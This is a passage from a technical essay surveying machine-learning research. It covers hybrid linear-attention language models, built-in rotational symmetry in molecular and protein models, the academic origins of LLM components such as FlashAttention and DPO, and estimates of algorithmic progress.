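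In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team compared three models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The team trained each model on 400 billion tokens in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, then on 80 billion in texts of up to 32,000. One model used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, with either Gated DeltaNet or a 128-token sliding window in the rest. Across nine tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and programming, full attention averaged 49.9 percent, the sliding-window hybrid 51.2 percent and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 53.8 percent. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests.

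The layers that need less compute won on quality in these tests, but the tests use short inputs, where those layers save the least. Gated DeltaNet passes its inputs through a small convolution, and the built-in bias this creates towards neighbouring words may partly explain the result. The Qwen team says the results don't show which component is responsible. Training each model took about 9×10^21 FLOP, or roughly 80 days on four A100s, so a well-equipped university could repeat the experiment.

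Late in the pretraining of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model, the team replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones. The sparse layers' index merges every four tokens, which cuts the quadratic scan to a quarter. The model's average on eight general tests rose from 75.9 to 76.8, and its score on finding information in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens rose from 90.1 to 93.0.

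The team also found that removing position information from the full-attention layers made little difference during pretraining, but after the later stages of training it made the model much more likely to keep writing without stopping. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no position information in any layer, so this problem may depend on other design or training choices.

K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet that can forget different parts of its memory at different rates. Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 58 times as many. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 attend to the full text. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 and switches the other 24 to DeepSeek's form of sparse attention, which selects up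 to 2,048 earlier tokens.

Moonshot also had to solve the caching problem that had deterred MiniMax. According to Kimi's launch post, the company wrote prefix caching for the new layers and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. More than 90 percent of the input in Moonshot's programming service comes from the cache, so the layers would have been a poor choice without caching.

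NVIDIA mixes Mamba with attention. Its 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), has 28 Mamba-2 blocks, 28 feed-forward blocks and only 6 attention blocks. The company has also released a Transformer, a hybrid and a pure Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters. The Transformer and the hybrid differ in several other design choices, according to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), so comparing them does not isolate the effect of replacing attention with Mamba.

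### Whether the mixture's gain depends on scale

A comparison at one size can't show whether a gain will hold at larger sizes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports scaling laws for a Transformer, a network of Gated DeltaNet layers alone, and a hybrid with full attention in every fourth layer. It uses the same kind of formula as the optimizer studies, with one term for model size and one for data. The hybrid had a clearly smaller coefficient on the data term, while the exponents of the three designs were statistically indistinguishable. On this evidence the hybrid's gain is scale-invariant, meaning that it needs a fixed fraction of the Transformer's data to reach the same loss. As in the optimizer studies, though, runs over a narrow range of sizes often can't determine an exponent precisely.

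The balance between model size and training data can also bias a comparison. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) finds that Mamba does best with larger models and fewer tokens, while Transformers do best at about 20 tokens per parameter and hybrids fall in between. A test at 20 tokens per parameter would therefore favor the Transformer.

On present evidence, linear attention works as a component but not as a complete replacement for full attention. The companies above keep full or sparse attention in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the attention-type layers, because no fixed-size memory can return an arbitrary earlier token exactly. The recurrent layers they adopted differ from the ones Tay and colleagues tested. University researchers contributed the delta rule and much of the gating, and companies combined the layer types at scale and added fast GPU code and caching. The reduction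 in operations grows with text length, but the evidence for better quality comes from tests at modest scale.

Even hybrid models may not yet work as intended. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University trained tiny hybrids to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank tokens. Designers expect the attention layers to handle such long-distance lookups, but the recurrent layers, which use Kimi Delta Attention, learned to copy first. This reduced the error and left the attention layers with little signal to learn from. When the researchers froze the recurrent layers' parameters, the attention layers' gradients grew to about ten times their usual size, and those layers quickly learned the task. If the freeze began early enough, the attention layers continued to do the copying after it ended.

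Ordinary text contains many more short-distance patterns than long-distance ones, so it should favour the recurrent layers in the same way. Shen and colleagues therefore froze the recurrent layers early in pretraining on real text, and the hybrids had a lower loss and did better at lookups and common-sense reasoning. Their largest model had 1 billion parameters. If training also favours the recurrent layers in models the size of K3, companies are paying for attention layers that do less than they could.

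## Physical symmetry built into models of molecules and proteins

Convolution builds in an assumption about images that is only mostly true, but some assumptions from physics are exactly true. When a molecule turns, for example, the forces between its atoms turn with it and are otherwise unchanged. University researchers did much of the work to build this symmetry into neural networks, and it should be among the built-in assumptions most likely to keep their value at scale. Yet AlphaFold 3, the best-known program for predicting the shapes of proteins, no longer builds it in. Researchers who model the forces between atoms still disagree about whether to do so.

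### Equivariance and a water molecule

Chemists simulate a molecule by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms slightly, and repeating this many thousands of times. Accurate forces come from quantum-mechanical calculations that need a lot of computing, so researchers train networks called interatomic potentials to approximate the results. These networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' types and positions.

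Consider a water molecule with its oxygen atom at the point (0, 0) and one hydrogen atom slightly too far away, at (1.1, 0). The bond pulls the hydrogen back with a force of, say, (−5, 0). After a quarter turn of the whole molecule, the hydrogen is at (0, 1.1) and the force is (0, −5), equally strong but in a new direction. For any rotation R and atom positions x, the forces f satisfy

f(Rx) = R f(x)

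A function with this property is equivariant under rotation. The energy is invariant, meaning that it stays the same however the molecule turns.

A plain network receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it treats (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1) as unrelated inputs and has to learn that rotating a molecule rotates its forces in the same way. The usual way to teach this is data augmentation, in which the training program rotates each molecule at random, rotates the correct forces to match, and uses the result as a new example.

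The alternative is to design a network that can't break the rule. The simplest design receives only distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged, and calculates each force from how the energy changes as the atom moves. Richer designs give each atom arrows that turn with the molecule, and combine them only in ways that preserve the rule, such as adding two arrows. More generally, a feature of order l has 2l+1 numbers. An order-0 feature is a single number, an order-1 feature is an arrow with three numbers, and an order-2 feature has five and can describe how an atom's neighbours spread out in different directions. Higher orders capture finer angular detail but need complicated multiplications that GPUs run slowly.

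NequIP, an interatomic potential developed largely at Harvard, is the standard example of what this can achieve. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning in quantum chemistry, NequIP trained on 133 configurations of water and ice and at least matched the accuracy of an earlier model trained on 133,500. A version limited to order 0 improved with more data at the same rate as other methods. Versions that used arrows or higher orders had a larger scaling exponent, so their advantage grew with more data.

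### AlphaFold 3 and the shapes of molecules

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its last stage, the structure module, gave each amino acid a position and an orientation, and its calculations did not depend on how the whole protein was turned. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced this module with a diffusion network, which starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step. The network works on raw coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry, so DeepMind trained it on randomly rotated copies of the structures. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariant designs, which have such symmetry built in. Open models that followed AlphaFold 3's design, such as Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, also work on raw coordinates.

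This is weak evidence that the advantage shrinks with scale. DeepMind had already found that simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only slightly, so the advantage may have been small from the start. It also wanted one program for proteins, DNA and drug molecules, and orientations designed for amino acids made that harder. A protein sequence also has no orientation, so a predicted shape is equally correct whichever way it faces, whereas a force model receives atoms in a particular orientation and must predict forces in that same orientation.

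Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023), in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, studied a similar problem at Apple. A molecule can twist into many stable shapes, and the task is to generate them from a list of its atoms and bonds. Their network, a general-purpose relative of the Transformer, predicts atom coordinates directly. The main competing method, Torsional Diffusion, predicts only how far each bond twists and takes the rest of the shape from a rule-based chemistry program. The table shows results on 304,000 drug-like molecules. A generated shape counts as a match if it lies within a set distance of a reference shape.

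| Model | Parameters | Reference shapes matched | Generated shapes that match a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torsional Diffusion | | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, small | 13 million | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, medium | 64 million | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, large | 242 million | 84.7% | 66.8% |

The plain network outperformed the competing model and improved with size, but Wang and colleagues did not enlarge the competing model too. The competing model's chemistry program also failed on 25 of 102 very large molecules because of its hand-written rules, not because of symmetry.

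The data may also have helped the plain network. In a test on smaller molecules, Wang and colleagues gave each training molecule one random rotation, fixed throughout training, and results on the unrotated test molecules got worse. They suspect that the quantum calculations behind the data leave molecules in a standard orientation, so the network had less to learn about rotation. When they chose new rotations for every pass through the data, results were only slightly worse, and a larger network, still without built-in symmetry, recovered most of the loss.

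### A faster force model from Berkeley

Qu and Krishnapriyan (2024), in *The Importance of Being Scalable*, first examined why EquiformerV2, a leading equivariant force model, gets more accurate as its features go from order 2 to order 6. Higher orders also add parameters, so they enlarged other parts of the low-order versions until all the networks were the same size. Many of the low-order versions then had errors comparable to the order-6 version's. Even a version with order-0 features came close once it was given a simple summary of the bond directions. Much of the apparent benefit of higher orders had come from comparing networks of different sizes.

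Qu and Krishnapriyan then built EScAIP, which uses ordinary attention instead of the slow multiplications. They tested it on Open Catalyst 2020, a dataset of catalyst structures with 73 atoms on average. With 146 million parameters, EScAIP had a force error of 12.8 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, compared with 14.6 for an EquiformerV2 with 153 million. On the same type of GPU, EScAIP processed about 75 structures a second, compared with 8 for EquiformerV2. When both models had about 85 million parameters and were trained on only 2 million structures, their errors were nearly equal, at 20.2 and 20.5.

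EScAIP still has a good deal of symmetry built in. Its inputs are distances and other quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, and only the final step, which predicts the direction of each force, can break rotational symmetry. Qu and Krishnapriyan found that allowing this improved accuracy. They also measured how closely the predicted forces turned with the molecule. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score rose from between 0.2 and 0.3 before training to above 0.99 afterwards. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against high-order features than against symmetry itself.

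### Two measurements of the scaling exponent

Brehmer and colleagues at Qualcomm measured scaling exponents for an ordinary Transformer and an equivariant one of similar design, using compute budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. The models predicted how solid objects move as they fall and collide, a task with the same symmetry as molecules.

The scaling exponents were 0.268 for the plain network and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals. The equivariant network had about half the error at every compute budget, so its advantage appears not to depend on scale. The advantage is also large, because with exponents near 0.25, halving the error takes about 2^4 = 16 times as much compute. If the fitted exponents were exact, the two curves would meet at about 10^27 FLOP, but that is 100 million times the compute of the largest experiment.

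However, these figures count theoretical operations. Networks with the same count differed up to tenfold in actual training time, partly because the equivariant software used GPUs poorly, and a difference that large could erase most of a sixteenfold gain. The equivariant network also did much better than the plain one when data were scarce, but training the plain network on rotated copies of the data for thousands of passes closed the gap.

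*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found a very different result for molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, at the Mila institute and McGill University in Montreal, trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces. Each run used one A100 GPU and made a single pass through 34 million molecules. All four networks repeatedly update their representation of each atom using information from nearby atoms.

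| Network | Built-in geometry | Largest size | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None for rotation | 79 million | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Arrows | 63 million | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 8.3 million | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Features up to order 4 | 3.7 million | 0.403 |

By the fitted formulas, eSEN's compute-equivalent gain over the plain network is about 2 when the plain network's budget is 10^15 FLOP and about 39 when it is 10^17. The ranking by exponent also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in GPU-hours instead of operations. Below about 10^16 FLOP, GemNet-OC has a lower fitted error than eSEN, so a researcher comparing the two at a smaller budget would have picked the model that does worse at larger budgets.

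Adding five rotated copies of each molecule to the loss, to teach the plain network the symmetry, multiplied the compute by six and left the exponent unchanged. Averaging predictions over several rotations at test time lowered the error only slightly. In a separate test with 1 percent of the data and 100 passes over it, rotated copies prevented the network from memorising its examples, but the exponent was still 0.14.

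The table also suggests that rotational symmetry is not the main cause of the differences. EGNN respects this symmetry exactly, yet its exponent is only slightly better than the plain network's. GemNet-OC and eSEN, which use richer geometric detail, show larger improvements. NequIP's results are consistent with this, since its order-0 version also respects rotational symmetry but has no better exponent than other methods.

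Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Brehmer and colleagues modeled colliding objects, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh modeled molecular forces. Brehmer and colleagues also built some knowledge into both of their networks, such as the fact that solid objects keep their shape. Their plain network was a Transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not get an ordinary Transformer to learn, so they used a simpler plain network, which may have been a weak baseline. They also used less compute. By their formula, their largest plain run took about 4×10^17 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of Brehmer's maximum, and their largest eSEN had under 4 million parameters. They tuned three of the networks at about a million parameters and took eSEN's settings from earlier papers.

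### Force models in 2025 and 2026

Meta has developed both kinds of model. Its UMA models build on eSEN and are equivariant. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues trained them on half a billion structures (*UMA*, 2025). The medium version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure.

AllScAIP, which Meta and Berkeley researchers introduced in March 2026, learns rotational symmetry rather than having it built in. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model still benefits from extra information about angles and distances. The table gives the model's force error in the same unit as before.

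| Training structures | Parameters | With extra geometry | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 35 million | 9.35 | 10.21 |
| 4 million | 85 million | 6.88 | 7.55 |
| 102 million | 35 million | 6.61 | 7.22 |
| 102 million | 85 million | 5.10 | 5.23 |

The extra geometry lowered the force error by 8 to 9 percent in three of the four cases. When both the data and the network were large, it lowered the force error by only 2.5 percent and slightly increased the energy error. Increasing only the data or only the network size would not have revealed this change. The model without the extra geometry also runs more than three times as fast.

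AllScAIP did not clearly beat the equivariant approach. With 102 million training structures, the medium version of eSEN had a lower force error (4.76 against 5.24), while AllScAIP had a lower energy error (0.64 against 0.84 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom). AllScAIP's lead on energy comes mostly from an attention layer that connects every atom to every other, which eSEN lacks. When Qu and colleagues removed that layer and the extra geometry, the energy error rose to 0.96 and the force error to 6.15, both worse than eSEN's. AllScAIP also has several physical rules built in, including energy conservation in the versions that derive forces from the energy.

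Other recent models keep equivariance. *DPA4* (2026) describes a family of models built from equivariant blocks that competes on Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of models that predict which crystals are stable. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, trained new versions of NequIP and its relative Allegro on up to 113 million structures. Better software made training 5 to 10 times as fast, so the longest run took about 750 GPU-hours, or about two days on 16 GPUs, the standard limit for one user of Harvard's Kempner Institute. The slowness that counted against equivariant networks was therefore partly a software problem. But the largest NequIP, with 32 million parameters, improved less than expected from the trend in smaller versions.

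Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, describe an ongoing debate over whether to build physical symmetry into these models. The main argument for doing so is physical consistency. If a model's energy changed when a molecule turned, a simulated molecule could start spinning with nothing pushing it. The arguments against are that models without built-in symmetry run faster and are easier to scale. Some researchers also think the constraints make networks harder to train, but Creed and colleagues find little clear evidence of this in realistic models.

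*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that when data are scarce, training on rotated copies of the data can give better accuracy than building rotational symmetry into the model, while some built-in methods improve faster as data grow. The 2020 Vision Transformer experiments showed the opposite pattern for convolution, which helped on small datasets but lost its advantage on large ones.

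## Where the methods inside current large models were invented

Researchers still disagree about the best design for force models, but large language models now have many parts in common. Tracing each part of a finished industrial model to the experiments that introduced it is therefore another way to test the claim about academic methods.

In September 2026 the chip company AMD released a language model with its training code and data mixtures. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active for any one token. AMD pretrained it on 7.1 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2×10^23 FLOP by the usual approximation, or what four A100s would compute in three years at peak speed. The model is small by 2026 standards, but much larger ones contain the same parts.

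The table lists the main parts. The compute figures are estimates from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) of the total for the experiments in each original paper. The times in brackets are for four A100s at peak speed.

| Part | What it does | Introduced by | Scale of the first experiments | Larger model that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer attention | Lets each token draw on earlier ones | Google, 2017 | 4.0×10^19 FLOP (9 hours) | Llama 3, 405 billion |
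| Latent attention | Stores keys and values in compressed form | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.6×10^23 FLOP (4 years) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | University of Edinburgh, 2015 | 9.0×10^18 FLOP (2 hours) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
| AdamW | Updates the parameters | University of Freiburg, 2017 | 1.8×10^19 FLOP (4 hours) | DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion (some parameters) |
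| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in a similar range | University of Edinburgh, 2019 | 1.4×10^20 FLOP (30 hours) | DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion |
| Rotary positions | Encode the order of tokens | Zhuiyi Technology (company), 2021 | 9.6×10^19 FLOP (21 hours) | DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion |
| SwiGLU | Gates the feed-forward block | Google, 2020 | 5.6×10^20 FLOP (5 days) | DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Uses a few of many feed-forward blocks | Google, 2017 | Up to 137 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion |
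| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster on GPUs | Stanford University, 2022 | 6.2×10^20 FLOP (6 days) | Llama 3, 405 billion |
| DPO | Trains on people's preferences | Stanford University, 2023 | Up to 6 billion parameters | Llama 3, 405 billion |

Universities introduced five of the ten parts. Budget matters more than employer here, though, and seven of the ten needed less compute than four A100s provide in a week. The Transformer counts as an academic method by the definition used here, because Google's researchers trained every model in the original paper on one machine with eight GPUs. Those GPUs had a combined peak speed little more than a quarter of a single A100's.

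### What the parts do

Byte-pair encoding began as a data-compression technique. Rico Sennrich and two colleagues at Edinburgh adapted it to help translation programs with rare words. The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. If "low", "lower" and "lowest" are common in the text, it might merge "l" with "o", then "lo" with "w", and represent "lower" as "low", "e" and "r". A model can then process an unfamiliar word as a sequence of familiar pieces.

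AdamW refines Adam, which Diederik Kingma at the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba at the University of Toronto published in 2014. Ba and two Toronto colleagues then introduced layer normalization in 2016. It subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, so (1, 7) becomes (−1, 1). RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

y = x / √(mean of x²)

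RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which is 5 for (1, 7) and gives (0.2, 1.4). According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from a university in Abu Dhabi, RMSNorm performs about as well as layer normalization with less computation.

Rotary positions rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose one pair rotates 10 degrees per position. A query at position 7 rotates 70 degrees and a key at position 3 rotates 30, and position affects their score only through the 40-degree difference. Tokens at positions 107 and 103 have the same difference, so the model can learn a rule about distance once and apply it anywhere. Rotary positions may fall out of use, since the 250-billion-parameter model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses no position information, and neither does Kimi K3.

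Noam Shazeer at Google introduced SwiGLU, the gate that did best in Google's re-test. He tried several kinds of gate and did not explain why they worked. The gated block multiplies two lists of numbers, and SwiGLU first passes one of them through the function z/(1 + e^(−z)). *DeepSeek-V4* proposes replacing SwiGLU with a simpler function, because the exponentials and divisions can delay the chip between matrix multiplications. This delay becomes worth removing once engineers have sped up everything around it.

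Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues, mostly at Google, placed very large sets of experts between LSTM layers and used only a few experts for each token. In AMD's model, 26 of the 27 layers each have 64 such experts, and a small router scores them and sends each token to six. Together, these experts hold about 14.4 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 1.35 billion of them. Two more experts in each of these layers process every token. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the others would learn little, so the training program adds a number to each expert's score and raises it when the expert gets too few tokens.

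Latent attention, which had the largest first experiments of any part in Barnett's figures, is a company method by any definition. AMD's version compresses each token's keys and values into 512 numbers, compared with the 4,096 that 16 ordinary attention heads would store. This mainly saves memory when users run the model on long texts.

### Barnett's estimate of the compute behind 36 methods

Peter Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting researchers' computing power. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each, he worked out the total operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including ablations. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware where he could.

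Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out about half of the innovations. Nine innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they do the same calculation faster, which a few test steps can check. Of the other 27, 14 used no more compute than four A100 chips can provide in a month. However, two of those 14 were ways of splitting work among chips and needed far more chips at once.

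Fewer of the recent innovations were developed on small compute budgets. The compute used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year. Only one of the eight innovations from 2024 could be developed within a month on four A100s, and the other seven would take at least 20 months. If Barnett's trend continues, the median compute will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would take the four chips 25 years.

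That trend partly reflects whose models Barnett chose. Meta and DeepSeek developed seven of the eight 2024 innovations themselves, and he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. A company with a large cluster may also run a bigger experiment than the idea requires. Barnett's catalogue leaves out academic methods that companies adopted for other models, such as Muon, DeltaNet and Mamba. NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses Mamba.

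Barnett's figures underestimate how much compute researchers used, because they leave out unpublished failed and preliminary experiments. The ideas may have required less compute than he estimates, since researchers under a compute cap would have economised. He also excludes methods applied after pretraining, such as DPO.

The most important omission from cost estimates for academic methods is later testing at scale, which often costs much more than the invention. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes, for example, a 2024 experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections matched the baseline with about half the training tokens. DeepSeek then tested its constrained form of hyper-connections at 27 billion parameters before using it in V4. An estimate based on the first paper would leave out the experiments that persuaded DeepSeek to depend on the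 idea.

### FlashAttention

Tri Dao, later one of Mamba's inventors, developed FlashAttention with three colleagues at Stanford and one at the University at Buffalo. They started from the observation that a GPU computing attention spends much of its time moving data. An A100 GPU has 40 or 80 gigabytes of main memory. It also has memory beside its processing units that is roughly ten times as fast, but only about 20 megabytes of it.

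An ordinary attention program computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the whole table of scores to main memory. It then reads the table back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads them again to combine the values. With 65,536 tokens, the longest text AMD's model supports, one head's table has 4.3 billion entries and takes 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. The 16 heads of a single layer would need 137 gigabytes, more memory than an A100 has.

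FlashAttention computes attention without storing the full table of scores. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the fast memory, computes one block of scores at a time, adds its contribution to a running result, and discards the scores. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a total computed from all of a query's scores, including those in blocks not yet computed.

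The solution is to keep that total as a running sum too. Suppose a token's three scores are 5, 1 and 1, the matching values are 10, 20 and 30, and the first block holds the first two. The program computes

(10·e^5 + 20·e^1) / (e^5 + e^1) = 1,538.5 / 151.1 = 10.18

The second block adds 30·e^1 to the numerator and e^1 to the denominator, which gives 1,620.0 / 153.9 = 10.53. Handling all three scores together would give the same answer. The real version also tracks the largest score so far and subtracts it, because e raised to a large score would overflow.

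FlashAttention recalculates the attention scores when training needs them again to compute the gradient, so it does more arithmetic than the ordinary program. Dao and his colleagues measured both on the medium-sized GPT-2. FlashAttention needed 75.2 billion operations, compared with 66.6 billion for the ordinary program, but it moved 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3 and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

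This advantage could not fade with model size the way a better learning rule's might, because the output is the same apart from rounding. The model therefore learns the same things from the same text, and the scaling exponent cannot change. The saving happens inside each chip, and the chips in a larger cluster still have slow main memory. The saving matters more with longer texts, because attention is then a larger share of the work. An engineer can check all this in a few steps, without a long training run.

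The gain depends on hardware. FlashAttention's inventors measured the method on NVIDIA chips, and AMD later used it on its own. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a 314-billion-parameter model, cites a fourth version of FlashAttention designed for newer chips whose components have sped up at different rates.

### Direct preference optimization

A pretrained model continues text, and companies train it further to give answers people like. Before DPO, the standard approach was to have people compare pairs of answers, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then use PPO to adjust the language model towards answers the reward model scores higher. *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training the reward model and repeatedly generating answers add to the work.

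In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and five colleagues at Stanford showed that a little algebra removes both. The standard approach looks for a model π that earns a high reward r without moving too far from the reference model π_ref, its starting point. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible model is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

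r(x,y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer. But the reward model only has to explain comparisons. It assumes that people choose the preferred answer y_w over the rejected answer y_l with probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both rewards contain the same Z(x), so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the DPO loss, here in the form given in *MixDPO* (2026):

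loss = −log σ(β·[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

Every term is a probability that a language model already computes, so ordinary training on stored pairs of answers is enough.

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the model gives each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 10 percent more likely and the rejected one 10 percent less likely. With AMD's β of 5, the predicted chance rises to 73 percent and the loss falls to 0.31. With a β of 0.1, the same changes raise the chance to only 50.5 percent, so the model must move much further from its starting point to lower the loss by the same amount.

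DPO avoids generating answers during training, a step that takes more computation in larger models. There was therefore good reason to expect the saving to last at larger scale, but DPO's inventors tested only models with up to 6 billion parameters and left larger tests to future work. Meta later tested DPO on Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

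DPO is less firmly established in large-scale training than FlashAttention, because it matches the older method, PPO, only in theory, at the ideal solution. In practice, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO scores new ones and can correct mistakes the model has just started making. Not every company uses DPO. DeepSeek trained V4 with reinforcement learning in separate subjects and then combined the resulting models, and its outline of the process includes no DPO stage.

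AMD also found that DPO, run in the usual way, made its model less accurate, although the same recipe had caused no such problem in a model without experts. Liu and colleagues traced this to the program that balances the experts' workloads, whose settings suited the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. During DPO, 54 percent of tokens changed their top expert with balancing on, compared with only 5 percent with it off, and turning it off let DPO improve the answers. The failure came from combining two methods, but a company that stopped after the first attempt could easily have blamed scale.

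### Missing failures and undisclosed designs

The table lists only adopted methods and leaves out the number that universities proposed, so it cannot show how likely a new method is to be adopted. When Google and Tencent re-tested changes to the Transformer, most failed to help, which suggests that the chance is low.

Companies seldom publish the ideas they rejected, but *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one. While preparing a 400-billion-parameter model, the team tried SuperBPE, a published extension of byte-pair encoding that allows tokens to span several words. Their version needed about 29 percent fewer tokens for English text, but models trained with it did no better in small experiments, so they kept the ordinary method and did not test SuperBPE at full size. A catalogue like Barnett's has no entry for SuperBPE in this model,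 and it cannot distinguish a bad idea from one that needed a larger test.

Counting the models that use a method also overstates the evidence for it, because developers copy one another. The three mid-sized models in *K2-Horizon* take their depth, width and attention layout from Alibaba's Qwen3, and AMD took its tokenizer from DeepSeek-V3. The many models that use RMSNorm are therefore not all independent tests of it.

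The companies behind the leading closed models publish neither their weights nor their architectures. Liu and colleagues complain about this in the case of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models may contain the same university methods, or their developers may have replaced them with better ones. The table can therefore show that methods from small experiments work in models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, but not how much of the best models' performance comes from them.

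## How much of the measured progress depends on scale

The combined worth of adopted methods is usually measured as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute that a model needs to reach a given performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this compute had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

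### Estimating progress from published models

Ho and colleagues collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same three collections of text. For each model they recorded the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Newer models were also larger, so the team had to separate better methods from greater scale statistically. They started from the usual scaling law,

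loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

and replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N·e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(d(Y − Y₀))

If d is 0.5, a 2020 model learns as much from a given amount of text as a 2018 model of the same size would from 2.7 times as much. Because training compute is about 6ND, n and d together give the yearly growth in effective compute.

The best estimate of the halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, those limits correspond to gains of about 17 million times and 190 times, respectively. Ho and colleagues call the figure of 22,000 a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data.

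The formula also assumes that a better method multiplies a model's resources by the same factor at every size. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the scaling exponents change over the years, and these fitted almost as well. Their data therefore don't show whether new methods save a fixed share of compute or a larger share as compute budgets grow.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different objection. The formula treats all models published in the same year as having equally good methods, but some companies have better methods than others, and they choose their budgets after seeing how well those methods work in small tests. Suppose a company with better methods leads the market using a modest amount of training text, while a weaker rival uses far more to keep up. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods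 will conclude that extra text hardly helps, and will credit too much of the improvement over the years to better algorithms.

Whitfill finds a hint of this in β, which measures the benefit of more text. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so it could be nine times too high. Taken literally, the correction would divide the logarithm of the total gain by nine, shrinking a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold.

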